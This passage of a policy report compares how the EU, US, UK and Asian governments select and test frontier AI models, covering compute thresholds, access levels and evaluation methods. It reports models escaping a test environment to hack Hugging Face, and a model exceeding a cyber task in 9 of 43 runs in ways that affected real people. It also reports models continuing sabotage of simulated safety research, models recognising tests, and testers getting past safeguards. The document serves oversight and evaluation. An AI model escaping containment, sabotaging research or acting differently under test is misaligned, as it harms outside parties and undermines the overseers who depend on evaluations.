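Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses information, access or a required measure, or that breaches its duties under the Act, even though the Act uses the word "request" at every stage. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

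The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it evaluates a model or imposes a measure. It can also accept the provider's commitments and make them binding instead of imposing a measure. A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Executive Order 14409 provides no comparable procedure for a developer whose model the NSA designates under it.

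#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against model providers until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, that Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 became usable together on that date. The Act as passed gave providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

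The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, had found the office very cooperative before August, but in the new requests it assumed that companies had already classified their models, drafted their documents and appointed a European representative.

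The Commission has opened three channels for outside information. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach within the AI Office's remit. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider for failing in its duties. People who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. These channels could be important because the office would otherwise learn about a model mainly from the company that made it.

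OpenAI confirmed that two of its models got out of a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Act may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment, and a break-in at a software platform might not qualify.

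Capacity is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market supervision by March 2026, but this delay matters less for general-purpose models because the Commission alone supervises them.

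#### Access before release

It is less clear whether the Commission can require access to a model before its public release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. Under the Act's preamble, providers are expected to test their models before first placing them on the market. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market. A developer could argue that Article 92 does not yet apply to an unreleased model. A model that a company kept for its own staff would raise a similar difficulty.

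Lawyers have not settled such questions. The Institute for Law & AI and the University of Cambridge have begun a legal commentary on Chapter V. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, who advised the AI Office on the Code of Practice, says many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

The UK institute often sees a model before release, but only if the developer agrees. The EU's AI Office can compel a company to give it access to a model that is already on sale, but by then a recall may come too late.

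### South Korea, Japan, China and Singapore

South Korea is the closest Asian parallel to the EU. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect a business and order it to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for defying a corrective order rather than directly for a poor risk assessment. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. An order to stop would therefore be a greater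 threat to a global developer than the fine. The Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, does research and testing, while the ministry holds the legal powers.

Japan also has a law, the AI Promotion Act, but it contains no penalties. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the Prime Minister, and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Under Article 16, the government investigates cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and then gives guidance or advice. Businesses have a general duty to cooperate. The government had already established the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The institute has published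 voluntary guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming. Officials can still apply pressure through publicity, government contracts and existing laws on matters such as privacy, and Japanese companies often follow official guidance that has no legal force.

In China, a standards body writes the guidance and a separate regulator enforces the law. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version, which is voluntary, classifies risks, including the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control, and suggests countermeasures for each. The binding rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose *Interim Measures* on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company offering a public service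 that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. TC260 supplies much of the detail for these assessments, including a national standard on the security of generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. Chinese officials therefore have more control over public release than officials in Britain or the United States, but the assessments concentrate on politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. The measures also exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China. A group of research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes, but it has no regulatory powers.

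Singapore has no general AI law and has focused on testing tools and voluntary guidance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that promotes and regulates digital industries, published a governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. It also supports AI Verify, a set of open-source testing tools. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University has served as Singapore's AI safety institute since May 2024. These measures help companies test the applications they build, which most evaluations of frontier models do not cover, but they give officials no special right of access to unreleased models from American or Chinese developers.

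Several other governments have set up bodies that follow the voluntary model. Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 under its innovation department. India announced one in January 2025 that distributes its research among universities and other partners. Australia announced its own in November 2025 to test advanced AI and advise existing regulators.

### What the international network can do

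Britain coordinates the international network of institutes, which helps its members measure things in the same way. Members have held joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same or similar tests and compare the results. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change a score. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

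If two institutes obtain different scores for the same model, a developer can quote the more flattering result, and a minister cannot easily tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. Joint exercises can find the cause. They also help smaller countries, which can adopt a tested method without building it themselves. Safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages, and the language tests address this gap, which developers may neglect.

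The network is not based on a treaty. It cannot require a company to share a model, set a common limit on risk or sanction a member, and membership gives no institute a right to another's confidential results. The European AI Office can fine a developer, while most of the other members advise or do research. China was not among the ten founding members, so the network began without one of the two countries that produce most frontier models.

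Britain lost access to new American models for 17 days, beginning in September 2026, even though both countries belonged to the network. In November, Burnham offered to share the UK institute's expertise with other countries, which could make the network more useful. But those countries will receive methods and advice, not access to the newest models, unless developers agree to provide it.

### The mandates compared

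| Body | Legal basis | Power to compel | Main document or product | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Commerce Secretary's statement, 2025 | None | Testing guidance, including the draft uplift protocol | Testing by agreement |
| UK institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | None | Evaluations; Inspect software | Testing by agreement; drafting proposed international standards |
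| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Information, model access, restriction or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Code of Practice (voluntary) | Enforcing since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act | Documents, inspections, corrective orders; fines up to 30 million won | The Act and its decree | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
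| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | None | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | Voluntary; AI Promotion Act in force since 2025 |
| China's TC260 | Role in the national standards system | None itself; the internet regulator enforces binding rules | *AI Safety Governance Framework*, second version | Voluntary framework alongside compulsory checks on public services |
| Singapore's media development authority | No general AI law | None specific to frontier models | Governance frameworks; AI Verify | Voluntary; agent framework added in January 2026 |
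| International network | Agreement among governments | None | Joint tests and shared guidance | First guidance document completed in 2026 |

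## Deciding which models are covered

Developers release far more AI models than any government can test, so every assessment scheme needs a rule for choosing which to cover. The five main kinds of rule are based on the computation used in training, measured capability, the size of the developer, designation by an official, and the developer's own declaration. Most schemes combine several of these. For example, the EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to models as capable as the most advanced ones, and uses training computation to presume which models those are.

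### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

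Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

| Rule | Training compute | Effect | Does it catch the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Above 10^23 | Suggests that a model is general-purpose | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Yes |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 or more | A condition for the safety duties | No |
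| California's and New York's laws | Above 10^26 | Model counts as a frontier model | No |
| President Biden's order (revoked) | Above 10^26 | Reports to the government | No |

The developer would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of the same size. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards N. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion for each token would therefore need the same training compute as the one in the example.

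The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also allow training compute to be estimated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports one of the Commission's examples, in which a model trained for 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s used 6.5 × 10^23 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in this kind of work, so the chips in the example ran at about half their maximum speed.

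Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is easy to quantify and detect, and that only a few companies make the chips. Governments nevertheless rely on developers to report their own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, Britain and the United States under Biden's order all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

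A compute threshold alone also cannot separate general models from specialised ones. The 10^23 threshold in the EU guidelines applies to models that generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only for a narrow task can fall outside the rules even if it exceeds the threshold. This exclusion makes sense for a speech transcriber but less sense for a model that designs proteins. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23, lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

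### Where compute misleads

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer in the example could use its model to generate 2 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the smaller model would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, 75 times fewer than the larger one, but it could gain much of the larger model's ability. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, says the EU guidelines address this by also counting the original model's compute. That works when one company makes both models. A company that distils a rival's model does not know the rival's compute, and if it broke the rival's terms of use, it has a reason not to disclose the distillation.

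Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, is another gap. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 6 × 10^24 operations, or enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Someone could remove a model's safeguards or train it intensively on hacking with a tiny fraction of that compute.

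Developers and users can also improve a model's performance by using more computation when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The paper reviews existing legal thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model.

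*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two quantities:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at the time of use)

The weights a and b are ones a regulator would have to choose. If they were equal, a developer who cut training compute tenfold and used ten times as much compute on each answer would get the same score. The paper calls the method imperfect, and it would be hard to use to decide which models are covered. Training compute is fixed by release, but each user decides how much compute to use afterwards, so one model could have many different scores.

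Finally, training methods keep getting more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model was competitive with leading American models on many benchmarks of the time.

A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models, and it also covers more ordinary ones over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months, which means tenfold growth in about 20 months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI,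 also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had made a review one of its priorities for 2026 but had not committed to a new figure by April, although observers expected tens of models to pass the old one within months. Raising the threshold would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also exclude more of the efficient, capable ones, some of which already fall below the current figure.

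### Size, designation and declaration

Some rules depend on the developer as well as the model. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold protects universities and small firms from costs they could not afford. However, revenue reflects a developer's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger its models pose. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it had any revenue.

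The EU can make exceptions to its compute rule case by case. The Commission may designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, and the law firm Paul, Weiss lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The number of users also counts, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as having systemic risk.

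Designation is the EU's best way to cover distilled and efficient models, but somebody has to notice the model and make the case for designating it, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that put the review of the compute threshold ahead of work on the criteria for systemic risk.

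Developers usually start the process by declaring their own models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and must explain how it calculated the figure. In the United States, developers approach the government voluntarily, with little guidance. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the American framework who summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

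### Measured capability and the secret threshold

A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a compute or revenue threshold does. A model that can break into well-defended computers is equally dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train. A test of hacking ability would cover a distilled or heavily fine-tuned model that can do this and exclude a large, harmless one. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach, with a classified cyber threshold that the NSA applies.

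The main drawback is timing, because officials can't test a model until it exists. By the time they know whether a model is covered, its developer has usually spent most of the money to build it. The order lets developers ask about a model still under development. But Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Testing a near-final version shows what customers will get, but it leaves little time to change the model or the launch.

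A capability rule is also slightly circular, since the government has to test a model to learn whether the model should be tested. This is manageable with a handful of developers, but if there were hundreds, officials would need an easier way to decide which models to examine first.

Results also depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the best performance out of a model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each hacking task in a benchmark, and the threshold is half of the tasks. With one attempt per task, the model completes about 10% of them and falls short. With ten independent attempts per task, its chance of completing each one at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so it passes. Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, so the gain would usually be smaller. A threshold still means little unless it specifies the attempts, tools and time allowed.

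Secrecy makes the American threshold harder to work with. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered. At a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, companies could read the final framework but not scan or photograph it, so even attendees had to work from memory. A developer that is unsure where the threshold lies cannot easily design a model to stay below it, or set aside time for a review if it expects to cross it. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, said nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

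Secrecy is much easier to justify for the test tasks than for the rest of the programme. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified but told Mitchell there is "no good reason to hide how the program works." Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep their tests classified and publish a separate screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would solve most of the planning problem with little risk to security. Attackers would learn nothing about the hacking tasks from an approximate compute figure, and officials could still review a smaller model that worried them.

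The framework also seems to add conditions to the order's test of cyber capability. Axios's sources said a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security, but that the framework did not clearly define either of the last two terms. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

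### The reported exemption for open-weight models

The word "closed-source" excludes open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption on 5 August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Open models are often cheaper to use, but price was not the criterion. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they might add open models later. Just over a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

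The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, thought it was probably meant to help the United States compete with China, whose companies make many of the best open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described the exemption as a possible sign that officials wanted more American open models. Businesses like open models because they can adapt them and keep their data on their own machines. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the meeting, but no report shows that he asked for the exemption.

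A more practical argument is that open models were not yet as capable as the best closed ones, so a review would have taken up their developers' time and found little. The framework also depends on companies that want good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, which the government would have to restrict by other means, such as procurement rules.

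However, a review before release is most useful for an open model, because the developer cannot recall it afterwards and users can remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, also warned that the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. That objection is weaker, because American open models are also exempt.

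Lower capability does not really justify exempting open models, because one that falls below the cyber threshold would escape review anyway. The exemption matters only for an open model above the threshold, which is both dangerous and impossible to recall. The revision that WIRED reported would remove most of this problem, but its wording would matter. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes "frontier" as "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An open model six months behind the leaders may never count as frontier-level, even if it can do everything that alarmed officials about a closed model six months earlier. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking ability would cover that open model.

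### Models used only inside a company

Rules tied to release can miss a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access period depends on a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins if the developer has no such plan.

A model can cause harm before it is released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to an analysis by Hugging Face that Mitchell cites. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model. The August framework reportedly requires secure storage and detailed access logs during the government's review, but by then employees may have been using the model for months. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release.

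European law is less clear. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases publicly. The Act's preamble partly supports this reading. It exempts a company's own model from the general duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, a preamble only guides interpretation, and the Act's exclusion of research models supports the opposite reading. A company would have a weaker case for exemption if its unreleased model writes code for a product it sells in Europe than if it only runs experiments on the model.

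A legislature could avoid the difficulty by having duties start when training ends or when staff first use the model. California's law partly does this, since it requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

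## How government evaluators test a model

Evaluators start with a question about a threat. They then get access to the model, choose tasks, try to bring out its best performance, score the results, repeat the runs and report to the developer. A mistake at any stage can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### The threat question

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test, so evaluators break it into narrower questions, and each needs its own method.

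| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the model know things that would help an attacker? | Question set with an answer key |
| Could it take over a company's network without human help? | Agent task in a simulated network |
| Can a novice do more in a laboratory with the model than without it? | Uplift study |
| What dangerous help could a specialist get from it? | Expert red-teaming |
| How hard is it to get past the model's protections? | Safeguard test |
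| Would it sabotage its user's work if it had the chance? | Propensity test |

Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, while most other tests measure what it can do or help people do. The two can differ, since a model may be an excellent hacker but never attack anything unless told to.

The UK institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems using a range of methods, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

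### Levels of access

What evaluators can find out depends heavily on what the developer gives them.

- **The public interface.** Evaluators use the same product as customers. This shows what an ordinary user would get, but a refusal or a filter may hide an ability that the model still has.
- **A version without safeguards.** The developer switches off the filters. Evaluators can then see what the model could do for someone who had defeated its protections.
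- **Internal reasoning.** Many models write out their working before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. Evaluators who can read it may learn why a model failed or whether it suspected a test.
- **The weights.** With the numbers that make up the model, evaluators can run it on their own machines, train it further and examine its internal activity. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, but developers of closed models rarely grant it.

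A model may still refuse requests with its filters off, because training also teaches it to refuse. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech reported that when the UK institute tested a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, the model still refused in 64% of runs in one experiment. An evaluator with only the public interface would see even less of what such a model can do.

Outside evaluators also often have to rely on information from the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see its reasoning. It based most of its assessment on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This saved METR a great deal of work, but it could not have rerun most of the benchmarks in the time it had.

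Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a deceptive model might never write its suspicions down. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK institute found that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The models it had tested before could manage six-minute problems at most.

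### Question sets

The cheapest test is a set of questions that a computer marks. A model can answer thousands in an afternoon, and evaluators can give the same questions to every new model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to these tests, and the agency took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

The US centre has relied largely on benchmarks to evaluate Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Adoption has little to do with how dangerous a model is,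 though it affects how many people a flaw could reach.

The centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Hong, a reporter for the Korean site Digital Today, says it used nine benchmarks in five areas. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) combines the scores and puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. The centre has since published assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai.

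A model's measured lag in months depends on the choice of benchmarks. The AI Security Institute looked only at cyber capabilities and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The British and American figures may both be right, since a model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other subjects. The shorter lag is the relevant one for an official worried about cyberattacks. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

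Question sets have two well-known weaknesses. The questions may leak into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory. A model may also answer questions about laboratory work correctly without being able to do the work or teach a beginner to do it.

### Agent tasks in simulated networks

Evaluators can test a model's cyber capabilities by watching it attempt hacking tasks. In a capture-the-flag task, an AI agent must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the agent must carry out a long series of steps in a simulated network of many machines.

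The UK institute used both on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It then attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges.

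Counting steps gives more information than a pass or fail, because it separates a model that nearly succeeds from one that never gets started. It can still mislead. Mythos Preview failed a range called "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

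The main weakness of the institute's ranges is that they had no active defenders. They also lacked some of the defensive tools common in real networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. It plans to add monitoring and live incident response to later ranges, partly because undefended ranges have become too easy to show differences between the best models.

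Agent tasks can also endanger people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

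AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluations at the end of September, after tightening the limits on internet access, adding monitoring during the runs and reconsidering the design of the tests. The new limits make the tests safer but less like a real attack, so evaluators may now underestimate what a model could do with full internet access.

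### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures people's performance instead of the model's. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group attempts a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the other has the same tools plus an AI model. Assessors judge the results without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

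A biology trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a non-government research organisation, shows how carefully the method can be applied. It tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, including the statistical analysis, and used independent adjudicators. About 5.2% of the group with AI models completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the group with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

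The result was surprising because leading models were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. It suggests that novices could not get the knowledge out of the models or could not apply it in the lab. However, only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so the trial could not rule out that the models had roughly doubled the completion rate. Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind the frontier as of late 2026. The trial's design is still highly informative, but its results are weak evidence about current danger.

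The delay is hard to avoid because recruiting volunteers, training them in safety and giving them weeks of laboratory time take much longer than running a benchmark, and developers release new models every few months. Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they must choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Someone then has to argue that success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the US centre's draft guidance on such studies in November.

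A related design compares AI with people directly. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK institute and Stanford University used it to study persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. Some of the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive.

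To find the cause, the researchers restricted an AI to human typing speed and message length and coached the experts, who could then match it. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from delivering a lot of information quickly. The experiments covered only text conversations and did not test the other means of persuasion a canvasser has at the door. They also don't show how many people would choose to have a long political conversation with a chatbot.

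### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, a specialist works freely with the model to look for dangerous behaviour. A virologist might notice problems that grading against an answer key would miss, such as advice that would fail in practice or an unpublished detail that makes a difficult step easier. Specialists can also follow up an odd answer at once, which makes red-teaming the best method for finding unexpected problems.

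Results from expert red-teaming are hard to compare. Two virologists may disagree about the same conversation, and a different expert may test the next model. If the experts find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have run out of time. Governments also have few people with both the knowledge and the security clearance for the most sensitive subjects. Red-teaming is therefore most useful at the start, when evaluators can turn a specialist's discovery into a repeatable task and run it on every later model.

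### Safeguard tests

A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections resist people who want to misuse it. Evaluators act as attackers and record whether they succeed, how long it takes and how much skill it requires. The time taken is more informative than whether they succeed, because determined testers usually succeed eventually.

The UK institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. However, the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Protection still varied between companies. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but probably not a well-funded group, and one person who finds a method can share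 it with thousands.

In the US centre's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, while the American models complied with 8%. The method was already public, so these figures don't measure how well the models would resist a new attack.

For open-weight models, evaluators have to consider that users can retrain the model. The UK institute examined protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that the filtering worked and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but that further training by someone else might undo its effect.

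### Propensity tests

A propensity test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. They chose this setting because a model that secretly damaged safety research could weaken the controls on later, more capable models.

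In one version of the test, the evaluators give the model work in which sabotage has already begun and see whether the model continues it. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These rates apply to an artificial situation and not to real work, since few users will give a model work that is already partly sabotaged. They still matter for a developer that runs thousands of copies of a model on its own research.

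Propensity tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include. The institute advises caution with its results partly for this reason and partly because models increasingly recognise the tests.

### Elicitation

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators give it suitable software tools, try different instructions, let it work for longer and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. The result is a lower limit on the model's ability, because someone with better tools or more patience might get it to do more.

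The amount of computation a model can use during a test has become especially important, and evaluators usually limit it in tokens. The UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its cyber ranges. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached that limit, and the institute expected a higher limit to produce better results. In later work, the institute showed that raising the limit changes a model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

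Comparisons can go wrong if evaluators draw out one model's abilities better than another's. An American team that has worked with American models for years may know how to set them up well, then run a new Chinese model with default settings. Some of the Chinese model's measured lag would then come from the team's inexperience with it. Equal token budgets do not fully solve this, since a cheaper model lets an attacker buy more attempts for the same money. An agent's score will also overstate the danger if evaluators give it hints that no real attacker could supply.

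### Scoring

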